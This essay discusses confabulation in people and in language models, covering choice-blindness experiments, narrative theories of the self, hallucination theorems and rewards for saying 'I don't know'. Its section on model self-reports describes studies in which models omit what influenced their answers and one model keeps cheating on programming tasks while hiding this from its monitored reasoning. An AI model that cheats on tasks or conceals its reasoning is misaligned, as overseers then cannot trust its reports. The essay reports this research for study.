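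Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked about their reasons rarely look inward and instead rely on general beliefs about what usually causes what. To show this, they had students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moved the students were, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the effect. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same result, so an outsider could have guessed what the readers reported about their own feelings.

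Under this theory, Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right about their reasons whenever the true cause is both noticeable and plausible. A man who says he took an umbrella because it was raining is probably right, since rain is easy to notice and a plausible reason to take one. They admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

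Another problem with the stocking study is that its result describes a group and doesn't show which shoppers were wrong. If position had no effect, about a quarter of people would still choose the pair on the right, so some of those who denied its influence may have been telling the truth. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse a decision with its causes. A shopper may know that she compared the pairs and that the last one felt softest. She doesn't know that people tend to prefer the last thing they examine, and nobody could learn that by looking inward.

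Later evidence also suggests that people have partial access to the causes of their actions. A reanalysis of Nisbett and Nancy Bellows's follow-up experiment found signs that people had some access to their reasons. More recently, Adam Morris and colleagues asked people to choose between options with several features and then say how much each feature had counted. Their answers matched their choices fairly well.

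### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

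After leaving out two people who saw how the trick worked, the researchers had 354 switches. People noticed 46 (13%) at the time. The figure was no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed. People were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked very different. The same group later tried the trick in a shop, with jam and tea (Hall et al., 2010, *Magic at the Marketplace*). People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit.

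Some explanations of the switched faces were plainly confabulations, because they named something that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde. Others seemed to preserve the real reason. For example, a participant might look at a photograph of a solemn woman and say he had picked her because she smiled. Many were too general to classify, because they named features that every face has, such as a nose. Independent raters found the explanations of switched choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones.

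This result shows that the confidence and detail with which people give a reason are weak evidence that the reason is true. The speakers seem to have had no sense that their explanations were made up. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, on which people's explanations of their real choices may be confabulations too. That goes too far, since shopkeepers' failure to tell a good forgery from a real banknote wouldn't show that most banknotes are forged.

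The researchers say that most participants would have spotted the switches at once if the task had been to look for them, and that participants became suspicious after noticing one. Experimenters rarely swap photographs by sleight of hand, so people have little reason to check that they are holding the one they chose. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would notice such a switch. According to a review of his book *Brain Fiction*, the philosopher William Hirstein thinks a healthy mind can invent interpretations but also has processes that evaluate them and can stop them from being expressed. In this experiment, people seem to have been able to catch the switches but not to have been checking for them.

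### When a wrong reason is not a confabulation

Some people in these experiments who gave a wrong reason were making an honest error rather than confabulating. The student who said she answered "Tide" because her mother used it was reporting something true about her mother, and it may have contributed to her answer. She drew a reasonable conclusion from what she knew but missed one cause. A shopper who says that one of four identical pairs of stockings has a finer knit has made the claim up, because nothing supports it.

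P.S. falls somewhere between the two. He could see a chicken, a shovel and his own hand pointing at the shovel, and anyone who had not seen the snow might have guessed the same connection. His explanation was quite a good hypothesis about his own behaviour, but it became a confabulation because he gave it as if he knew it was his reason. He could have avoided this by saying, "I suppose it was for cleaning out the chicken shed."

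*Confabulatory explanations* argues that people are not at fault for failing to know the true cause, because they can learn about position effects only by studying psychology. But they could often notice that their explanation is false, since the stockings are in front of them. Jefferson, a philosopher who writes about invented moral reasons, follows Bortolotti in defining everyday confabulations as justifications that are usually false and that the speaker's evidence supports poorly or not at all. On this definition, being wrong about oneself is not enough to count as confabulating, and confabulation is a matter of degree because a speaker can have more or less evidence.

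People who cannot observe the cause of their own action can infer it and say that they are inferring. This weakens this version of the argument, as it did the version about gaps in memory.

### Whether a self needs these stories

The second half of the argument is that a continuous self depends on invented reasons. Its defenders often cite the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called the self a "center of narrative gravity" in a 1992 essay. A chair has a centre of gravity, which helps us predict when it will tip over, but no part of the chair is its centre of gravity. Dennett thought a self is similar. People produce a stream of stories about themselves, and the self is the character those stories are about, so no one will find it in the brain.

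Dennett illustrated this with an imaginary machine that writes a novel beginning "Call me Gilbert". Gilbert is only a character. Dennett then supposed that the machine is a robot that moves about in the world, and that Gilbert's adventures resemble what happens to the robot. When someone locks the robot in a closet, the story has Gilbert calling for help. Dennett argued that we would find it natural to treat Gilbert as a self, even if nobody inside the machine was having his thoughts.

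Dennett's description of the self as a fiction does not support the argument, because he meant that the self is an abstraction, and true statements can define an abstraction as well as false ones can. An accurate autobiography still has a central character. A chair's centre of gravity is also an abstraction, but anyone who puts it in the wrong place will be surprised when the chair falls over. The robot's story works because it matches what happens to the robot, and would work less well if it put the robot in a closet when it was in a garden.

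The American philosopher Marya Schechtman argued in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that people make themselves persons by understanding their lives as a narrative, and that this narrative must fit the basic facts. A man who believes he led the French army at Waterloo has a story about himself, but the story cannot make him the person who did. So someone who thinks a self must have a narrative can still hold that confabulation damages the self.

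In "Against Narrativity" (2004), the British philosopher Galen Strawson denies both that people naturally experience their lives as stories and that they ought to. He distinguishes Diachronic people, who feel that the self they are now was there in the past and will be there in the future, from Episodic people, who do not. Strawson considers himself Episodic. He knows that he is the human being who had his childhood, but does not feel that it happened to the self he is aware of now. He also warns that the more people retell their lives, the further they may move from an accurate understanding of themselves.

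If Strawson describes himself correctly, a person can live and think well without a continuous life story. But his evidence is weak, because it is mostly his own testimony and his reading of other writers, and Nisbett and Wilson showed how unreliable such testimony can be. Even if he is Episodic, he could still give a false reason for choosing a pair of stockings, because explaining one action doesn't require a story of a whole life. His objection therefore counts against the claim that a self needs a narrative, but not against the claim that people often invent their reasons.

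Some evidence suggests that invented reasons change people. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, including Johansson and Hall, had people answer a political survey and secretly reversed some of their answers. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they answered the questions again later, their views had moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still present a week later. It was larger if they had given arguments for the position that was not theirs. Explanations may therefore help make people more consistent over time, but in this study they made people consistent with answers the experimenters had chosen.

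### What "I don't know why I chose it" would cost

Bortolotti gives the most careful defence of invented reasons, without claiming that they are true. She thinks people who give them are often right about their own attitudes. For example, they may correctly say which option they prefer but explain the preference on poor grounds. She also thinks the explanation gives them a sense of competence and coherence that the truth, if they had it, could not so easily provide.

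She is probably right that a shopper would not feel more competent after learning that she had preferred the stockings because they were on the right. But instead of giving the false reason or the embarrassing one, the shopper could say, "I like these best, but I don't know why." That states her preference, which she does know, without making her look foolish. She might add that perhaps they felt softer.

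People who admitted they didn't know why they made a choice would still lose some of the benefit of inventing an explanation. *Confabulatory explanations* suggests that a confident answer makes a better impression on other people than "I don't know", and someone who could never explain any of her choices would seem odd. People may also enjoy believing that they had a good reason. Neither the stocking study nor the faces study compared the confidence or self-respect of people who explained a choice with that of people who declined to, so the size of the loss is unknown.

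Another benefit, Jefferson argues, is that people who explain an action by a moral motive may later try to live up to it, because they want to be consistent. If a man believes that he gave money to a beggar out of kindness, he may be kinder next time. She adds that the same desire can do harm when the reason is a bad one, because people may keep acting on it. But the man can commit himself to being kinder without making a false claim about the past. He can say, "I don't know why I gave him the money, but I'd like to be someone who gives out of kindness."

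Bortolotti et al. (2018) defend memory distortions in dementia and other conditions by pointing to different benefits. They argue that these distortions can help people keep exchanging information with others, get feedback and hold on to some important beliefs about themselves. A patient who has lost most of his memories may have no true story to tell instead, so he could lose a great deal by saying "I don't know." The shopper would lose only her explanation about the stockings, since she can still describe the rest of her life accurately.

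### How language models explain themselves

Language models also explain their answers fluently, and researchers can examine their workings more directly than a person's. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the model, used it to trace which internal patterns influenced the answer, and tested the results by changing those patterns in the original model.

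The model used two processes at once. One estimated the sum as about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include just one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate and a last digit are enough to give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

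The likely reason is that the model learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, but learned to explain addition from people's written descriptions of how they do it. Its explanation resembles the ones the Updike readers gave, in that an outsider who knew only how addition usually works would have given the same one. It is less clear that the model confabulated, because it may have taken the question to be about the usual method rather than its own, in which case its answer was correct.

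In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the stocking study. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models chose the first option more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasons for it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such answers, and only one mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test, slipping hints into questions for models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

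These results show that models often leave out what influenced them, but the models may still have access to it. Lindsey tested for this access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's internal activity for an idea, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, which performed best along with Opus 4, noticed and named the idea about 20% of the time under the best conditions. It almost never claimed to notice one when he had added nothing. In the capitals example, it mentioned loudness or shouting before it had written anything it could have inferred the idea from.

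Another of Lindsey's experiments closely resembles choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply, such as "bread" after a sentence about a crooked painting, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when he also added the idea of bread to its earlier internal activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on that earlier activity and not only on the text, which is a real but unreliable form of monitoring. Like Johansson's participants, the model explained a choice it had not made after the researcher tampered with the evidence.

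A success rate of 20% is low, and models have improved a good deal since 2025. Lindsey also warns that even when a model detects an idea, the rest of its description, such as how the thought feels, may be invented. Still, the result contradicts the claim that everything a model reports about itself is made up.

### Training for better self-reports

If a speaker can learn to explain its choices more accurately, its explanations may not have to be invented. Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues tested this in 2025 with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained the models to make choices, for example between flats, that followed randomly generated weights for features such as ceiling height. The training never stated the weights. The models were moderately accurate when asked how much each feature counted. Further training on accurate reports made their answers more accurate, including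 for kinds of choice that this training had not covered.

The same year, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe their own internal workings and likewise found that a model generally learned to explain itself better than another model could explain it, even if the other was more capable. Nisbett and Wilson had found the opposite with Updike's readers, who were no better than outsiders at explaining their own reactions.

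Self-reports can improve without weakening other abilities, but much depends on what the training rewards. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often mentioned this in its reasoning. When they penalised it for reasoning about cheating, it often went on cheating without mentioning the plan. Its reasoning then looked better but described its behaviour less accurately.

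Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem by asking the model for a separate "confession" after each answer, saying whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the answer. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke the rules and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average, and the researchers report little effect on the quality of its main answers. A confession covers what the model did, which is easier to check than why it did it. But the method trains only the model's account of its answer, so it does not discourage misbehaviour in the answer itself.

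## Whether a system that generates text must produce falsehoods

Several mathematical papers seem to prove that generating text makes falsehoods unavoidable, which would limit what training a model to report honestly on its answers could achieve. A proof that every system sometimes errs would support only the weak reading of premise 3, that every narrator occasionally makes mistakes. To reach premise 4, the argument needs a result about how often systems must err, or about what they lose if they stop erring.

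### Proofs that every model errs somewhere

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu and colleagues prove that every language model a computer can run will hallucinate. They count any answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination. Their proof uses a method called diagonalisation. They number all such models and a set of questions, then construct a world in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong, however its developers trained it. They also construct a world in which the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all earlier models as well, so every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

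*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from this that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations, and that models need outside help such as search tools and human checkers. But the proof does not show how often anyone would ask the questions a model gets wrong, so even infinitely many such questions need not cause frequent errors. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover problems within a model's computational abilities and offers little insight into probabilities. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the proof but argues that, with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can become negligible.

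The definition also makes the result a poor guide to confabulation. It counts every answer but the correct one as a hallucination, so "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever the question has an answer. By this definition, Henry would be hallucinating if he admitted that he couldn't remember how long he had been married.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on how often certain models hallucinate. They start from the fact that a language model can either predict text or produce it. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone that suggests the next word should treat "sandwich" as likely after "tuna". But a system that made up sentences about people's lunches would nearly always be wrong, even if each sentence sounded plausible.

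The theorem covers arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as someone's birthday or what they ate for lunch, but not sums, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala also assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, so bad data can't explain the errors.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday. Of these, 800 are about 100 famous people, with eight statements each. The other 200 are about people whose birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. In 1953, the mathematician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next such statement from the same source will be about someone new, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The estimate is the share of statements whose subject appears exactly once, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. This is reasonable because if you remove one statement at random, its subject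 will be missing from the other 999 only if the statement is one of the 200.

Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text, on average, with the same probability. About 20% of new birthday statements in real text will not be in the model's training data, so about 20% of the birthday statements a calibrated model generates must also be absent from that data. The model has no basis for distinguishing the true ones, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates and only one right one. Nearly all of these statements will therefore be false, as will about 20% of all the birthdays the model states.

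The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. Two thirds of the people in this example appear only once in the training text, but the famous ones come up more often, both there and in the model's output.

The full theorem subtracts some terms from this figure. With a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7 ÷ √n

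n is the number of training documents, so the last term is tiny for a large model. The term before it is also tiny for lunches. With 1,000 dishes and 1,000 restaurants, each lunch has a million possible versions, and the term is about 0.0003. But for birthdays it is 300 ÷ 364, or about 0.82, much more than the 20% it is subtracted from. The result is negative, so the 99% guarantee, taken literally, is uninformative for birthdays, though a later theorem fixes this.

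The limit could not be much higher. In 80% of its outputs, a simple program could repeat a birthday it has seen, and in the other 20% it could choose an unseen one at random. Kalai and Vempala show that such a program is very nearly calibrated and errs at most 20% of the time.

They also assume that, given the training data, no unseen fact is more likely than another. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the guarantee weakens as the training data grow if this assumption is relaxed, and eventually rules nothing out. Experiments support the general pattern but not the exact formula. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the weight of each term varied a good deal with the type of model, its size and the data.

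The theorem does not explain some of the best-known errors. The title of a published article usually appears in several places, such as its author's CV and various indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong. This applies to the title that GPT-4 completed incorrectly for Bown. Kalai and Vempala suggest that such errors may have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store titles.

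The theorem also doesn't show that monitoring must fail, as premise 3 claims. Kalai and Vempala cite research suggesting that models can often detect when they are hallucinating, and say this fits their result. They argue that even an ideally intelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately. Such a model might detect that it was guessing a birthday and still produce one, because real text contains birthdays.

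### Judging statements and producing them

OpenAI's 2025 paper, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extends the result to errors of every kind. Its main idea is that producing valid statements is in a sense harder than recognising them. The researchers imagine a test in which half the items are valid responses drawn from the training text and half are errors picked at random. The task is to identify the valid ones.

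Any language model can take this test. It counts as judging a response valid if it gives that response a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The researchers then prove that:

error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid responses ÷ number of errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model produces the responses above the threshold, taken together, with how often they occur in the training text. The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors and that there are finitely many plausible responses. It assumes nothing about how the model works, so the result does not depend on the model writing one word at a time.

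Suppose someone asks two models for the birthday of a person who never appears in their training text. When people in that text are asked for a birthday, they give the right date 90% of the time and say "I don't know" 10% of the time. The right date and "I don't know" both count as valid answers, and the 364 other dates count as errors. The first model imitates the text, so it says "I don't know" 10% of the time and otherwise picks a date at random. The second always says "I don't know".

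| | Imitates the text | Always says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the test | 45% | 45% |
| Valid responses ÷ errors | 2 ÷ 364 | 2 ÷ 364 |
| Miscalibration (δ) | 0 | 90% |
| Lowest error rate the inequality allows | 89.5% | 0% |
| Actual error rate | 89.8% | 0% |

Both models fail to recognise the true date, so they do equally badly on the test. The second avoids error only because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the text.

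Miscalibration usually sounds like a fault, because "calibration" normally means how well a speaker's confidence matches how often she is right. Someone who says she doesn't know a stranger's birthday is well calibrated in that sense, but she is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense if most people in the training text would have given a date. So the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* does not mean that a system with an accurate sense of its own ignorance must make things up.

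The theorem applies to base models because base training adjusts a model's probabilities to make the training text as likely as possible. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the responses above the threshold, scaling that probability up or down would improve the fit. Training therefore tends to bring δ close to zero. A model that always says "I don't know" fits the text very badly, so base training wouldn't produce it.

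But developers can build a system that never hallucinates. The researchers describe one that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after base training and less so after reinforcement learning (training by reward). Kalai and Vempala had used the same measurements, but warned that calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the kind in their theorem.

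The 2025 paper also gives a version of the once-seen limit for birthdays. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the data are about people who appear once, and there are 100 million such statements, a perfectly calibrated model must get at least about 18% wrong. The paper also shows that a calibrated model can come close to this limit, with an error rate of roughly 20%.

Some errors covered by the general inequality come from a poor model rather than missing information. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A better model can remove errors like this, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from text that doesn't contain it.

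The paper counts a biography as an error if it contains even one falsehood, which is a strict standard for anything as long as a story. If a model gets one detail in a thousand wrong, and the mistakes are independent, a biography with a thousand details has a 63% chance of counting as an error, even though a reader could trust almost every sentence. The researchers agree that counting degrees of hallucination would be natural in such cases.

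They also make an exception for fiction. Their mathematics allows this because the set of valid responses can differ between prompts. A made-up date is an error if someone asks for Kalai's birthday, but valid if they ask for the birthday of a character in a new short story. So the theorem supports premise 3 for a base model left to imitate text, but it doesn't show that later training cannot teach the model to tell the two requests apart. How well such training works depends partly on whether tests reward guessing.

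### Staying valid and covering everything

Neither theorem shows that a system that avoids errors must give up anything except imitation of its training text. Researchers have separately studied whether a system that produces only valid strings must produce fewer kinds of them. A string is any sequence of characters, such as a sentence, and a language here is a set of strings.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes the problem as a game. An opponent secretly chooses a language from a list that the system knows. The opponent then reveals the strings of that language one at a time, in any order, as long as each appears eventually. After each string, the system must produce a new one from the same language. Nobody tells it whether it was right. It wins if it never makes another mistake after some point.

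A toy version uses whole numbers, including negative ones, as the strings. The target is either all the whole numbers or all those from some starting point upwards. The system can win by adding one to the largest number it has seen, since the result belongs to every listed language that fits the evidence. But it can never be sure of the target. If it has seen every number from −3 to 50, the target might start at −3 or −4, or have no starting point.

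Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for any list of infinite languages, even an endless one, a system shown strings from one of the languages can eventually generate only new strings that belong to it. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) briefly describes their method. The system keeps a series of languages that fit the strings seen so far, each contained in the one before, and generates from the innermost one it has reached. The true language eventually joins the series, and from then on every string the system generates belongs to it.

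But the innermost language may be a very narrow part of the true one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early stage, when the system generates too broadly, to hallucination, and the later stage to mode collapse, in which a system produces only a limited variety of valid outputs. They ask how much of this conflict between validity and breadth is unavoidable.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered that for most collections of languages it is unavoidable, if breadth means being able to produce every valid string not yet seen. The toy language shows why:

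1. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the target starts at 0, a system with full validity and breadth must at some point limit itself to exactly the numbers from 0 upwards.
2. Once it does, the opponent reveals −1 and carries on upwards. The system must now settle on the numbers from −1 upwards.
3. The opponent then reveals −2, and repeats the trick for ever. If the system ever refuses to settle, the opponent stops going lower, and the system fails on that target.
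4. If the system always settles, the opponent ends up revealing every whole number. The target was all of them, but the system has repeatedly excluded everything below some point.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved their version for any system that writes text one piece at a time, as language models do, given examples drawn at random rather than chosen by an opponent. They credit Charikar and Pabbaraju's *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) with a collection of languages for which no system of any kind can produce every valid string without also producing invalid ones. This holds even if the system may leave out a finite number of valid strings, provided that the set of strings it can produce eventually stops changing.

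This is the closest mathematical counterpart to premise 4, because a system that excludes every invalid string also excludes some valid ones. But the result assumes that the system receives only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if it also receives strings labelled as invalid, it can achieve validity and full breadth for any such list of languages. In the toy game, a system can treat all the whole numbers as the target until it receives −4 labelled as invalid. Once it has also received −3 as a valid example, the target must start at −3. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a reason to use human feedback in post-training, which can identify outputs that a model should avoid.

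Later papers show that the result also depends on what breadth means. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) considers all the strings a system produces over the whole endless game. It finds that, by one measure of how much of the target these strings cover, a system can always combine validity with essentially perfect breadth. In the toy game, if the target is all the numbers, a system that never goes below the smallest number it has seen leaves out infinitely many numbers at every point. But it can eventually produce any number, because the opponent must eventually reveal lower ones. By a more local measure, the same paper finds that some targets force a system to leave gaps. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) examines local breadth further.

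*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) offers more support for premise 4. If a system has to achieve breadth in a timely way, rather than eventually, strong impossibility results return. The paper argues that allowing some hallucination makes breadth possible, and that a system can minimize this hallucination but not eliminate it. This is a real trade-off between breadth and accuracy, though a small amount of hallucination may be enough.

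However, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections of languages, a system gains no breadth by hallucinating more. The paper leaves open whether, under its definitions, there are any collections for which hallucinating more does add breadth. So these results do not establish the general link between errors and ability that the strong reading of premise 3 requires.

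### Stories in the target language

The comparison with storytelling fails because "valid" means only that a string belongs to the target language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the set of all grammatical sentences as an example of a language. In that language, "They cancelled my train because of a signal failure" is valid even if no train was cancelled, so a system can produce only valid strings and still make only false statements.

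Kalavasis and colleagues suggest a different reading, in which the target consists of facts about the world and everything else is a hallucination. An invalid string is then a falsehood, as premise 3 requires. But on this reading the cautious system loses some of the *true* statements it could have made, like the people in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment who withheld some correct answers to avoid wrong ones. It doesn't lose any stories, because made-up stories were never in the target.

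Suppose that every string begins with the label "Story" or "Fact". Any string labelled "Story" is valid, but one labelled "Fact" is valid only if it is true. A system that has learned these rules can produce every possible story without risking an invalid string. The conflict between validity and breadth remains among the strings labelled "Fact", where a cautious system may leave out some truths. Making it more cautious about those strings would not reduce the range of stories it can produce.

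A third label, "Guess", would help with true stories that have gaps. The woman on the railway platform could apply it to the signal failure, and the label would be valid whether or not the failure happened.

These labels show that a system can, in principle, stop making false assertions without losing any of its fiction, but not that developers can train a real model to do this. The toy system has separate rules for "Fact" and "Story" by definition. In a language model, the same network produces both, so training it to make fewer false assertions may also change how it writes fiction.

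## How a language model can say it does not know, and what that costs

A system with separate rules for facts and stories can decline to guess Adam Kalai's birthday and still make one up for a character in a novel. To do the same, a real language model needs an internal signal that it lacks the fact, training that rewarded it for acting on that signal instead of guessing, and the ability to recognise whether the user has asked for fact or fiction. A model that did all this reliably would be a counterexample to premise 3, the claim that nothing can keep invented content from passing as fact.

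### A signal that the fact is missing

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable kind of content.

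In Gemma 2 2B, researchers found one feature that responded to familiar names, such as LeBron James, and another that responded to unfamiliar names, such as Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player. The second feature also responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a nonexistent film called "20 Angry Men". Both features were present in the base model, before any training as an assistant, so a model can detect that a name is unfamiliar even if nobody has trained it to say so.

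The same features affected whether the assistant version answered questions. The researchers asked it 100 questions about unknown items while turning up the feature for unknown names, and it declined almost every time. It even declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they turned up the feature for known names instead, the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. These changes were about twice the size of the model's ordinary activity at that point, so they show that the features can change its answers, but not how much they usually do. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

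Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, found a related mechanism in the same model. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could not find a definite record of him. But when the researchers gave it only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball".

In the researchers' explanation, the layout of a conversation switches on a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the user asks. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that switch off the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". Batkin's name does not activate those other features, so the model apologises. When the researchers activated them artificially, the model gave Batkin a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

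This mechanism can fail. When someone asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the features for familiar names, which held back the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the features for familiar names strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any such intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

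The model recognised Karpathy's name but did not know his papers, and the mechanism did not distinguish between recognising a person and knowing their work. Readers in Bower, Black and Turner's study similarly mistook familiar actions for ones they had read about. Using familiarity to judge what a model knows works best when the person is a complete stranger to it. It is least reliable for people the model half knows, and wrong answers about them are also the most believable.

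These results help distinguish confabulation from guessing in language models. If a model has a working signal that it lacks a fact and answers anyway, it resembles Scott Alexander's pupil, who guesses by filling in bubble C. In the Karpathy case the signal was too weak, and "confabulation" fits better. But Lindsey and colleagues have only a partial explanation. Activating the features for unknown names did not make the model decline to name Jordan's sport, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

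### A reward for acting on the signal

A model that can tell it does not know an answer will still guess if its training rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". OpenAI reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The other gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained made-up material.

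The researchers propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle one, but its own formula gives 3.) A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

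p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by giving it. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer when it is more confident than the threshold and otherwise decline.

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a guessed birthday) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
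| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Koriat and Goldsmith's participants did much the same, withholding more answers when the penalty was higher. They knew the penalty, and OpenAI wants models to be given it too. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers often will do best when it is low, and one that declines often will do best when it is high. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best at every level by adjusting how often it declines. The researchers call this adjustment behavioural calibration. It doesn't require a model to imitate its training text, so the lower limits on a base model's errors don't rule it out.

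OpenAI illustrates the effect of grading with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by right answers alone puts o4-mini ahead by two percentage points, although it made almost three times as many errors.

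These are two different models, so training to abstain may not explain the whole gap. The newer model also still answered too often. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51, while a model that always said "I don't know" would score 0.

*TruthRL* (2025) tests the effect of the reward more directly by varying the reward used in training. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. A two-level reward scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, while a three-level reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

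Suppose the model writes three wrong answers and one "I don't know". With two score levels, all four score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. With three levels, the average is −0.75 and the abstention scores above it, so the model learns to abstain. If the model instead writes two right answers, one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the three-level average is 0.25. The abstention scores below that, so the model learns to answer. With two levels, an abstention never scores above average, and it scores below average whenever another answer is right.

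In the experiments, the two-level reward quickly cut abstention to almost nothing, while the three-level reward preserved it. With three levels, the model also abstained less over time on questions where the group of answers included a right one, so the reward was not simply making it say less about everything.

A model can also answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence with each answer. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The reward is that value minus the square of its difference from the stated confidence, a penalty called the Brier score.

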